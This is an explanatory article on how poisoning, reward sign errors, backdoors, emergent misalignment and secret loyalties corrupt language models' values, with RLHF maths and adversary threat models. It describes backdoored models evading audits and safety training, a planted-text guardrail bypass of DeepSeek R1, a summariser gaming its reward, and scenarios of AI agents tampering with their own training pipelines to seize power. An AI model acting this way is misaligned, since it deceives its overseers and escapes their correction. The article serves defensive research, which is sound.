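# Malware and deliberate tampering as causes of corrupted values in AI systems

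## How a model gets its values and what tampering means

Value corruption is a change in what an AI model pursues or prefers, rather than a loss of skill. A language model with corrupted values may write code and answer questions as well as it did before, but favour one company's products or slip weaknesses into the code it writes for certain customers. "Values" here means reliable tendencies to produce some kinds of output rather than others, and does not imply that the model has experiences or convictions. These tendencies come from the text a model trains on, the signals that reward some outputs over others, and the code that uses both to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does.

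Tampering is deliberate, unauthorised alteration of data, code, a reward signal, weights or hardware. An outsider, a supplier, an employee, a government or another AI system could do it. One method is malware, which is software written to act against the interests of the owner of the machine it runs on. Protecting a training run starts with knowing what the developer stores at each stage and who can change it.

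### The training pipeline

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which the developer gathers an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and trains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model does little except continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. A base model can imitate a patient teacher or a fraudster, and how readily it does either depends on its training text.

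Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The training method stays the same, but the text now consists of questions paired with good answers, so the model learns to reply as an assistant by default. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, used about 10,000 such examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, and Lambert reports that most were synthetic, generated by models including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The developers of those models therefore indirectly influenced Tülu 3's training data.

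The developer then collects preference data. A judge sees two or more outputs for the same prompt and picks the best, and the developer trains a reward model on these choices until it can score outputs nobody has judged. In reinforcement learning, the model under training, now called the policy, writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training code makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In these steps the developer specifies most directly which answers are better. They need much less data than pretraining. Lambert reports that InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for its reinforcement learning.

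Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, throughout training, and each stage loads a checkpoint from the stage before. The reward model usually starts from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, so altering that one file can affect both the model being trained and the model that scores it. Recent training recipes involve more checkpoints. Lambert describes pipelines that train separate specialists and then teach a single final model from all of them, with nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4.

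To deploy a model, an organisation copies the final weights to servers, or posts them on a public site for others to download and train further. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build applications on it, as Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, their taxonomy of attacks for NIST, the US standards agency. The table lists typical arrangements, which vary by developer.

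| Stage | What the developer stores | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text, or lists of web addresses to fetch it from; filtering code | Anyone who publishes on the web; dataset publishers; data engineers |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with good answers | Staff and contract writers; the developer of any model whose outputs enter the set |
| Preference collection | Prompts, competing outputs, the judge's choice | Labellers; the labelling company; whoever runs an AI judge |
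| Reward model | Its weights and training code | Machine-learning engineers; anyone who controls the training machines |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts, grading programs, answer keys, settings | The same engineers; authors of outside packages and purchased training tasks |
| Checkpoint | Weights, and the state needed to resume training | Storage administrators; any program with write permission |
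| Deployment | The served copy, its standing instructions, later fine-tuned versions | Cloud operators; model-hosting sites; downstream developers |

### From comparisons to a reward, and from a reward to behaviour

A judge's choice says that output A beat output B. Training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which gives each output a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

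P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its weights to minimise the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all recorded comparisons.

A reward model's training depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The model has no independent standard for a good answer and learns only from which answer was preferred. If somebody swaps "chosen" and "rejected" in a record, the same formula pushes the two scores in the wrong directions just as strongly. Vassilev and colleagues call this label flipping.

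A few thousand comparisons can be enough to change a model's writing style. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a passage from a book. After 5,000 comparisons, they preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original's 88% of the time when the target was cheerfulness and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarising was harder and took 60,000 comparisons.

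Maximising the reward alone goes badly, because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. Without a brake, the policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained for cheerfulness wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!". So the developer subtracts a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ).

Here x is a prompt, y an output, π the policy and ρ the checkpoint it started from. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over outputs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy produces outputs that ρ would rarely produce. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still starts from this objective and the Bradley-Terry loss.

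The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. In short, π is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). The proof takes a line or two. For a single prompt, the objective rearranges into β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and the formula above. The first part does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum comes where π matches the formula.

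Suppose the starting checkpoint gives a harmful answer 1% of the time and an acceptable one 99%, and a corrupted reward model scores the harmful answer two points higher. The optimal policy then gives the harmful answer 2.7% of the time with β = 2, 36% with β = 0.5, and practically always with β = 0.1. A reward error changes the odds exponentially, and a low β magnifies the effect. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 and 0.03 for their summarising tasks, with rewards scaled to a standard deviation of one. If ρ gives an output zero probability, no reward can raise it, which is one reason a tampered starting checkpoint matters as well as a tampered reward.

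Real training stops short of the optimum. When Ziegler and colleagues tested the method against a reward they knew exactly, a significant gap remained between the model and the optimum after two million training outputs, and further training closed most of it. The formula gives the direction in which training changes a model, but a short run may not move the model far in that direction.

It also helps with a dispute about where a model's character comes from. Lambert rejects the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later stages mostly teach it a format. He points out that later training now builds long chains of reasoning, and that its share of computing has grown since DeepSeek R1, which used 147,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning and 2.8 million for pretraining its base model. Whatever the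 proportions, ρ and r multiply each other, so a defender needs to guard both.

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert attributes this to longer training runs and to rewards for checkable tasks being less prone to over-optimisation. The second reason assumes that nobody has tampered with the checker. If someone has, there is no KL penalty to limit how far the corrupted rewards move the model from its starting point.

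Some pipelines have no reward model trained on human choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) proposed training the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This works because solving the formula above for r gives β · log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts one score from another. DPO leaves no reward model to tamper with or inspect, and false labels affect the policy directly. With AI feedback, a language model following written criteria makes the comparisons instead of a person, so that model's weights and the criteria also need protection. Automatic graders replace learned scores with a check, such as comparing a maths answer with a key or running tests on code. They don't depend on a labeller's taste, but the key and the program must be right. Lambert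 notes that this kind of training may go over the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, so one altered answer could be rewarded on every pass.

### Poisoning, theft, honest error and gaming

Data poisoning is tampering with training examples to change what a model learns. An attacker can do this without a break-in if the developer collects text from places the attacker can edit. Vassilev and colleagues use a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks that work through control of the model's parameters, such as publishing a doctored model for others to build on.

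A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Poisoned data or direct changes to the weights can create one. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or ordinary users would set it off and notice. NIST's glossary also calls a backdoor a trojan, which is confusing because in general computing a trojan is malware disguised as something useful. A backdoored model may contain no malicious program, only unusual weights, so antivirus software would have nothing to detect. Conversely, malware on a training machine might steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency without altering the model.

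Integrity means that nobody has altered data, code or weights without authority, while secrecy means that nobody has read them without authority. An attacker can steal a copy of the weights without changing the owner's model, or change the model without stealing anything. If a developer publishes its weights, they are no longer secret, but everyone who downloads them still needs them to be intact. The defences also differ, because secrecy depends on who can read a file and integrity on who can write to it. But theft can make later tampering easier, because an attacker with a private copy can practise on it.

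NIST's term "integrity violation" is broader than tampering because it also covers attacks on a finished model through its inputs, such as hostile instructions hidden in a web page the model reads. These attacks can make a system misbehave badly, but they don't change its weights.

Bad values also arise without an attacker, usually through an honest error or through a model gaming its reward. The work by Ziegler and colleagues contains both. In one case, a code change accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. In the other, a summariser learned to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers had been told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that they wanted to work quickly and that copying is quick to check. The signal reached the model as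 the labellers gave it, but it rewarded the wrong thing.

A finished model may look the same in all of these cases. A change is tampering if somebody made it on purpose and without authority, and the evidence for that is usually outside the model, in access logs, code history and provenance records, which show where each item came from and what was done to it. Even with those records, tampering can be hard to tell from honest disagreement or error. Labellers in the 2019 work agreed on the best of four options 38% of the time for cheerfulness and 46% for Reddit summaries, where guessing would give 25%. When honest labellers disagree that often, a few strange choices from one person are very weak evidence of tampering. A competent insider would presumably also try to make a malicious code change look like a mistake.

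### Hashes and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the full contents of a file. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a string of 64 characters however large the file is. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single letter in a terabyte of text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first, so if a developer records a dataset's hash today and gets the same hash next month, the data has not changed.

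For training sets that consist of web addresses, Vassilev and colleagues recommend that the publisher list a hash for each item and that whoever downloads the data check it against the list. A mismatch shows that an item changed, but it doesn't prove tampering, because web pages often change for innocent reasons. The larger weakness is that an attacker who can replace both a file and its published hash will pass the check.

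A digital signature lets people check whether a file has been altered since it was signed. The signer has two linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one that anyone can have. Software uses the file's hash and the private key to make the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. If an attacker alters the file, the signature will no longer match, and the attacker cannot make a valid new one without the private key. The protection therefore depends on who can use the private key and whether the person checking can confirm that the public key is genuine.

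Hashing or signing a file cannot reveal whether it was tampered with beforehand. A dataset poisoned before that point will pass every later integrity check because it has not changed since. Trained weights are harder still to verify. A hash can show that a checkpoint is the one the developer saved, but it cannot easily show that the checkpoint is what the approved data and code should have produced, because repeating a large training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers.

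## What damage tampering can do to a model's values

A defender who cannot rely on hashes alone has to know what damage to look for in the model. Tampering can make a model worse at everything, reverse its values, add a single behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, shift its character across many subjects, or make it secretly favour one party. Some of these are much easier to notice than others. The table assumes ordinary testing before release, mostly skill benchmarks, checks that the model refuses harmful requests, and people reading sample answers.

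| Outcome | What changes | What ordinary testing shows |
|---|---|---|
| General degradation | The model loses skill or coherence but gains no new aim | Falling scores, usually obvious |
| Inversion of values | The model produces what its judges ranked lowest | Obvious in almost any sample, if somebody reads one |
| Triggered backdoor | One planted behaviour appears on a rare input | Nothing, unless a test happens to contain the trigger |
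| Broad shift of character | Some answers turn hostile or harmful on many unrelated subjects | Little on skill tests, more on open-ended questions |
| Hidden loyalty | Outputs favour one undisclosed party | Very little, unless testers already suspect that party |

A defender has to rank these kinds of damage by how much harm a deployed model would do and how likely it is to pass tests. Inversion is probably the most harmful per answer, but a developer who reads a handful of samples will catch it. Backdoors and hidden loyalties deserve the most attention, because ordinary tests can miss them entirely and an attacker with a particular aim has little use for a model that is openly broken or malicious. A broad shift of character falls in between, and it can also happen without an attacker.

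### General degradation

Crude tampering usually makes a model less skilled rather than corrupting its values. If someone flipped the labels on a random half of the preference records, the reward model would have nothing to learn, and reinforcement learning would push the policy in meaningless directions. The resulting loss of skill shows up on benchmarks.

Damage to a model's values is easy to confuse with damage to its abilities, because a model that fails to follow a question may write something that a judge scores as hostile. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for models damaged by fine-tuning, therefore measures capability and coherence alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour. It also pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one, so that a tester can see how much of the change comes from fine-tuning itself.

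### The 2019 sign error

In 2019, a bug in OpenAI's training code quickly taught a GPT-2 model to write sexually explicit text after every passage, however innocent. Ziegler and colleagues were fine-tuning the model to write cheerful prose, and had told labellers to treat explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, even if their attitude was positive. Then somebody accidentally flipped the sign of the reward while reorganising the code. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished.

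A flipped reward would usually produce incoherent text. Ziegler and colleagues explain that the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. They don't show the code, and taken literally the explanation does not fit what happened. There are four possible combinations of signs:

| Reward | KL term | What training pushes towards | Likely text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Subtracted, as intended | ρ · exp(r/β) | Fluent, and what labellers wanted |
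| Correct | Added | High scores and distance from ρ | Gibberish that scores well |
| Reversed | Added | Low scores and distance from ρ | Gibberish that scores badly |
| Reversed | Subtracted, as intended | ρ · exp(−r/β) | Fluent, and what labellers most disliked |

Adding the KL term rewards the policy for writing improbable text. Continuations in this task were 24 tokens long, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If the policy always wrote the same random 24-token string, its KL divergence from the starting model would typically be at least 24 × log(50,257), or about 260. With β = 0.1, that is a bonus of at least 26, while the rewards had a standard deviation of one. The bonus would far outweigh the rewards, and the model would learn to write nonsense.

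Reversing both the reward and the penalty should have produced gibberish, but OpenAI got fluent text, which fits only a reversed reward with a working penalty. The penalty probably changed sign twice. Ziegler and colleagues define a combined reward, R = r − β · log(π/ρ), which already contains the penalty. Reversing R gives −r + β · log(π/ρ), which leads to gibberish and matches their remark that a flipped reward usually produces incoherent text. If the bug also reversed the penalty inside R, the penalty's two reversals cancel and leave −r − β · log(π/ρ). The Effective Altruism Forum user Writer, in a video script written with Jai, similarly guesses that one deleted minus sign could have inverted a variable that the code used in two places.

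Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt, one good, one dull and one vile, with starting probabilities ρ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards r = (1, 0, −1). With β = 0.5, the optimal policy is (0.934, 0.063, 0.003). Reversing the sign of the rewards changes it to (0.072, 0.268, 0.660), so the probability of the vile answer rises from 0.3% to 66%. It would rise further if the starting model had not favoured the good answer. With β = 0.1, the reversed rewards produce the vile answer more than 99.9% of the time.

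The better a reward model has learned what people dislike, the more reliably a training run with the reward's sign flipped will produce it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have let a labeller halt the run. That implies labellers were reading the outputs during training. If so, their honest low ratings may have made matters worse, as Writer points out, because they taught the reward model to score explicit text low, and the flipped sign turned those low scores into high rewards. A short automated test of the reward's sign could have caught the bug before the run began.

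### Inverted values in advanced systems

The incident often comes up in a debate about far more capable systems. Most writing on AI catastrophe concerns a system that pursues a goal unrelated to human welfare, typically making paperclips, and kills people as a side effect. A system with inverted values would pursue whatever people value least, which could include keeping them alive to suffer. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, uses "hyperexistential" for outcomes worse than quickly killing everyone, and argues that designers should stay well away from any design that could produce one. If a system contains an exact statement of human values, V, changing a single sign could make it maximise −V. An extortionist could also use V to identify the most effective threat against the system.

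One patch Yudkowsky considers is to add a decoy to the system's goal, making it U = V + W, where W ranks some harmless event, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, as the worst possible outcome. If U changes sign, the system fills the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. Yudkowsky thinks this would fail, because a system able to revise its successor's goals would work out that the event is a danger only because it appears in W, and would delete W. Choosing an event that sometimes happens anyway might avoid this, if W had so little weight that the system would put little effort into preventing the event. Even then, the decoy wouldn't help if an error reversed V but not W. The 2019 bug seems to have been of that kind, since it reversed one part of the objective and left the other part working.

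His deeper solution is to avoid giving an early system a full account of human values. It would do limited tasks, avoid side effects that its operators had not approved, and contain no information about which outcomes are worse than death. Developers have instead trained models on web text, which contains plenty about what people dread, and used preference data to train reward models to tell bad answers from worse ones.

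Yudkowsky sees less danger where labellers give death and everything worse than death the same label. Many automatic graders today similarly mark answers only as right or wrong. If the dull and vile answers in the example above had both scored 0, inverting the reward would give probabilities of (0.169, 0.623, 0.208). The vile answer would still be a third as likely as the dull one, as it was in the starting model, because the inverted reward would raise both probabilities by the same factor. A model trained with a reversed maths checker should therefore make its usual mix of mistakes, but more often. Reversing a reward model trained on graded human judgements is more dangerous.

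A reversed reward sign can produce competent bad behaviour, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019, because reinforcement learning now begins with a model that has already learned language, code and a great deal about people. The most common reply is that the error would show early in training, when the system is still weak and somebody can switch it off. Some versions of this reply rely on the outdated assumption that the system starts out knowing nothing, in which case a reversed reward would probably teach it nothing useful. The error would still be visible during training, because training changes a model in small steps and a policy can earn a reversed reward only by producing bad output. But somebody who can stop the run has to be watching, and nobody was during the GPT-2 run.

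Sceptics also point out that a flipped sign would produce something horrific only if everything else worked almost perfectly. A system with a poor description of human values, reversed, would pursue something odd instead. This fits current reward models quite well. The KL penalty kept GPT-2 to text that its reward model could score reliably. Without the penalty, which many reasoning models are now trained without, an inverted reward model would more likely drive the policy into text that exploits the reward model's errors. Such text looks like ordinary degradation and is easy to spot.

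Changes made after training are harder to dismiss, because the model has already passed its tests. One altered bit could ruin a program with an explicit goal, but a language model has no line of code that specifies its values, and reversing a few of its billions of weights would probably have no noticeable effect or produce noise. The nearest equivalent is activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's internal activations while it runs. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering can cause broad misbehaviour. If a developer relied on steering to keep a deployed model honest, an intruder could presumably reverse the sign of those numbers. Further training after release could also corrupt a model's values, and the argument about early warning then works only if someone tests the model again.

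### Triggered backdoors

A backdoored model's test scores can look normal, and trying every possible trigger is impractical. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 127 trillion three-token sequences, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

Testers can sometimes find a badly made backdoor because it activates by accident. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) saw a simple backdoor activate on ordinary inputs during training. Further safety training does not reliably remove backdoors, as Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024).

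The damage depends on what the attacker planted and how often the trigger comes up. A backdoor that inserts a security flaw into code for one customer could seriously harm that customer and go unnoticed by everyone else. With a basic backdoor, the attacker has to choose the trigger and the behaviour in advance, and cannot easily adapt either to unforeseen circumstances.

### Emergent misalignment

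An attacker may be able to change a model's character without describing the new character in the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which *Nature* published in January 2026, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, all unrelated to programming.

Later experiments replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect in the open model families Qwen (Alibaba), Llama (Meta) and Gemma (Google). It can come from a single rank-1 adapter, a very small add-on that changes a weight matrix in only one direction. Chua and colleagues (2025) studied a version in reasoning models that combines the broad shift with a backdoor, which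 would make the shift much harder to find.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows how large the damage can be. After Llama-3.3-70B was fine-tuned on risky financial data, the share of its answers that were misaligned rose from zero to 40.7%, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell only from 56.3% to 46.2%, so a developer who ran MASK alone could easily have missed how much the model's character had changed. Steering the damaged model towards honesty raised its MASK score to between 74% and 80%, well above the original score, but at least a fifth of its answers were still misaligned.

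Papers disagree about how often this happens. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of the effect. Twelve models is a small sample for estimating a correlation, and the strongly affected Llama model has only 70 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by contrast, describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. The benchmark's review of earlier work notes that the misalignment rate for identical outputs shifts substantially with the choice of judge or scoring threshold. The effect is real, but a figure such as 40.7% applies only to a particular model, dataset and scoring method.

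Stopping training early offers some protection. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Where a developer could not inspect intermediate checkpoints, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one fine-tuning task and found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results are compatible if stopping early works by fitting the bad data less closely. The protection depends on the developer controlling the length of the run, so it should help against poisoned data but not against an intruder who can change the training settings.

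Researchers have not agreed on why such narrow data has such broad effects. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted a model's activations in similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test questions, which suggests that it changes something the two have in common. They could also partly predict, from the model's activations before fine-tuning, which questions it would later answer badly. The damage therefore depends on the starting model as well as the bad data, so the same poisoned file may harm two developers' models to very different degrees.

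Zhang and colleagues stress that the damage is also uneven across questions. A short test can therefore miss it. If 1% of answers are misaligned, a tester who reads 100 answers has a 37% chance of seeing no misaligned ones. Refusal tests may miss it too, because emergent misalignment differs from a greater willingness to comply with harmful requests. A model could refuse to help with a crime and still give cruel or reckless advice in reply to an innocent question.

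### Hidden loyalties

A model has a hidden loyalty, which most of the literature calls a secret loyalty, when somebody has deliberately made it advance a particular party's interests without disclosing this. That party, known as the principal, could be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) treats secret loyalties to the leaders of institutions as a key risk factor for a small group using AI to seize power. Anyone attempting a coup normally needs many people to cooperate, and that check would be weaker if AI systems that secretly favoured one person did much of the work of armies and ministries.

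The worst scenarios involve AI systems that do AI research. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* summarises a scenario from later work by Davidson (2026), in which secretly loyal systems tamper with their own training pipelines to give their successors the same loyalty, and eventually take power for the principal. The loyalty could then persist even after a developer replaced the original model.

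Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts these loyalties along two scales. The first is how broad the conditions that activate the loyalty are, from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to the model continuously assessing the situation. The second is how broad the resulting actions are, from one action fixed in advance to whatever the model thinks will help the principal. A loyalty that is narrow on both scales is close to an ordinary backdoor. One that is broad on both would be more like a human agent working undercover, and the model would have to be able to judge when it could safely act.

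*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to a LessWrong post with the same title as Forethought's agenda, the model's developer, xAI, called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. By that account, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, because nobody planted it. The case shows that a model can favour one person without its developer intending it, so similar behaviour in another model would not prove tampering.

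Experiments have so far covered only narrow changes to a model's values. Lamerton and Roger built small models with a concealed loyalty to one politician. Auditors who could only converse with the models mostly missed the loyalty, whereas an AI monitor reading the training data flagged poisoned examples. The auditors did a little better once they knew who the politician was. They failed partly because the behaviour appeared less reliably in their conversations than in the researchers' own tests, and because the audits were small. A loyalty that seldom affects a model's behaviour is hard to find but also less useful to the person it serves. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make such a loyalty more reliable, and they warn that carefully crafted data might also evade the monitor.

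The broader kind may be even harder to detect, because each favour can look like a reasonable judgement. Suppose a model should pick at random between two equally good bids, but picks the principal's bid 55% of the time. A tester who already suspected this principal would need about 780 such comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. A tester with a list of a thousand possible principals would have to repeat the test for each one, and could expect about 50 false alarms.

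## Working out who could tamper, and where

A threat model records what a developer needs to protect, who could alter it, what they would want, and which changes nobody would notice. It can shorten the list of suspects for a test of hidden favouritism, which gives far fewer false alarms with five suspects than with a thousand.

### Building a threat model for a training run

Besides the obvious assets (data, reward models, graders, code and checkpoints), a developer has to protect whatever it uses to check them, such as data filters, recorded hashes, signing keys and access logs. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that an attacker could swap a data filter for a less accurate one, or tamper with the examples used to train it. Poisoned text would then get through even though the attacker never modified the dataset.

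More people may be able to write to these assets than a list of file permissions shows. An administrator may be able to grant herself new permissions, and an outside package usually runs with the permissions of the engineer who installed it. Users can influence training without file access if the developer learns from their ratings. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a group could repeatedly coax biased answers out of a chatbot and give each one a thumbs up. It also helps to break access down by subject. If a company has 50 labellers and only one reads Estonian, that person may supply 2% of the labels but decides alone which Estonian answers the model learns to prefer.

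An attacker's motive affects which assets they target. Banerjee and Aarne separate sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. A saboteur can succeed with crude damage almost anywhere in the pipeline. Subversion takes more precision, so it favours attackers who can see how the developer filters its data and tests its models.

The last step is to work out what evidence each possible change would leave. According to Banerjee and Aarne, setting weights to zero leaves zeros that can be seen in the file, and adding random noise to weights causes a jump in the model's error that is noticeable when compared with logged checkpoints. If an attacker trains a corrupted model separately and swaps it in, both signs may be absent, so the developer has to check the file against a recorded hash. Poisoned web text leaves no trace in the company's access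 logs.

Likelihood is harder to judge. RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) and scored attacks from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation was to succeed. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 64%. Attempts that rely on the same trick aren't independent, since one good filter could stop them all.

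The table applies these steps to a typical large developer. "Documented" means somebody has publicly reported a real case, and "argued" means the threat follows from the adversary's access and motives.

| Adversary | Web text | Bought data, labels and ratings | Training code and graders | Weights and machines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protesters and propagandists | Publish it | User ratings | Little access | None | Attempts documented; lasting effect on values argued |
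| Annotators and data vendors | Same as the public | Write it | Training tasks they sell | None | Argued |
| Employees and executives | Choose and filter it | Choose and edit it | Write it | Direct, for some | Interference with training documented; planted loyalties argued |
| Criminals | Publish it | Bribery, break-ins | Malicious packages, stolen passwords | Stolen passwords | Break-ins documented; corrupting values for profit argued |
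| States | Publish it at scale | Recruits, front companies | Recruits, break-ins | Break-ins, hardware suppliers | Sabotage of other industries documented; of AI training argued |
| AI agents acting without authority | Publish it | Write synthetic data, act as judges | Write code | Any access they hold or steal | Break-ins documented; corrupting a successor argued |

### Protesters and propagandists

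Anyone can publish text for a crawler to collect, and some people already do this for political reasons. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Some artists use Nightshade, a tool that makes images harder for AI systems to learn from through changes that people barely notice. Supporters hope to discourage companies from scraping creative work. They mostly threaten a model's skill, since they want it to work badly rather than adopt their views.

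The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, comes closer to attempted value corruption. ExecutiveGov, a news site about US government contracting, cites a study from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that describes the network's coordinated attempt to make AI models repeat Russian disinformation. It also cites research by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that found popular chatbots citing the network's websites. A chatbot that cites a page has often just found it through a web search, so these citations don't show that the propaganda changed any model's weights. If the weights didn't change, the operator could fix the problem by blocking those sites, without retraining the model.

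One outsider reportedly changed a commercial model through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. They cite an account that Pliny co-wrote. Confirming the claim independently would probably require DeepSeek's training data, so the case is good evidence of an attempt but weaker evidence of how the bypass worked.

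Sources disagree about how well filtering protects developers. According to TechRadar, it makes a commercial chatbot hard to poison, but systems in hospitals, banks and government agencies are easier targets because they often use narrower data and fewer checks. Banerjee and Aarne are less confident in filtering. They cite an experiment in which 250 documents, about 287,000 tokens in all, were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter caught 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to publish 250,000 to get 250 through. That is a lot for one protester, but perhaps not for an organisation with many websites and a language model to write the text. However, the experimental backdoor only made models produce gibberish, and changing a model's opinions may take much more data.

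### Annotators, vendors and employees

Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny for data from outside suppliers such as Scale AI. They also suspect that developers vet data for the later stages of training less carefully than web text, because developers expect attacks from the public and underestimate insiders. Paid annotators are possible suspects because they have access to preference data. Most have more reason to rush than to corrupt a model, but someone with a political aim could apply for the job or bribe an existing annotator. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, and each could also work at a labelling company.

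Employees can do more damage than outsiders because they know which changes the company monitors. In 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for disrupting model training. Banerjee and Aarne rate insider attacks as moderately likely and consider prosecution a partial deterrent. They worry most about executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. Junior engineers have less authority, but they work directly with the data and weights and attract less attention.

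It can also be unclear whether a change ordered by an executive is authorised. If a chief executive tells engineers to make a model favour the company's political allies, the engineers who do so are following instructions. The change is unauthorised only if the company has rules that bind the chief executive too, such as a specification of the model's behaviour that only the board can change. A threat model therefore has to include whose approval is needed for each kind of change, or it will leave out the people best placed to plant a hidden loyalty.

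### Criminals, states and AI agents

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main threats because ransomware and theft pay better for less work. They consider an attacker who buys certain shares and then biases a model used by financial firms towards them, but think the effect on trading would be too unpredictable. Their argument is less convincing for coding models. They imagine an attack in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding agent, which then writes exploitable bugs into software at banks, defence contractors and government agencies. An extortion gang would also value access to that many organisations. The main obstacle for criminals is probably the cost and uncertainty of planting such a backdoor, and both could fall. Terrorist groups have clearer political motives, but Banerjee and Aarne expect them to manage only crude poisoning of public datasets.

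Banerjee and Aarne consider states, which have the most resources, the most likely attackers. They cite earlier sabotage such as the malware Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, which attacked industrial control systems. Neither case involved AI training. But many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no state has tampered with a training run.

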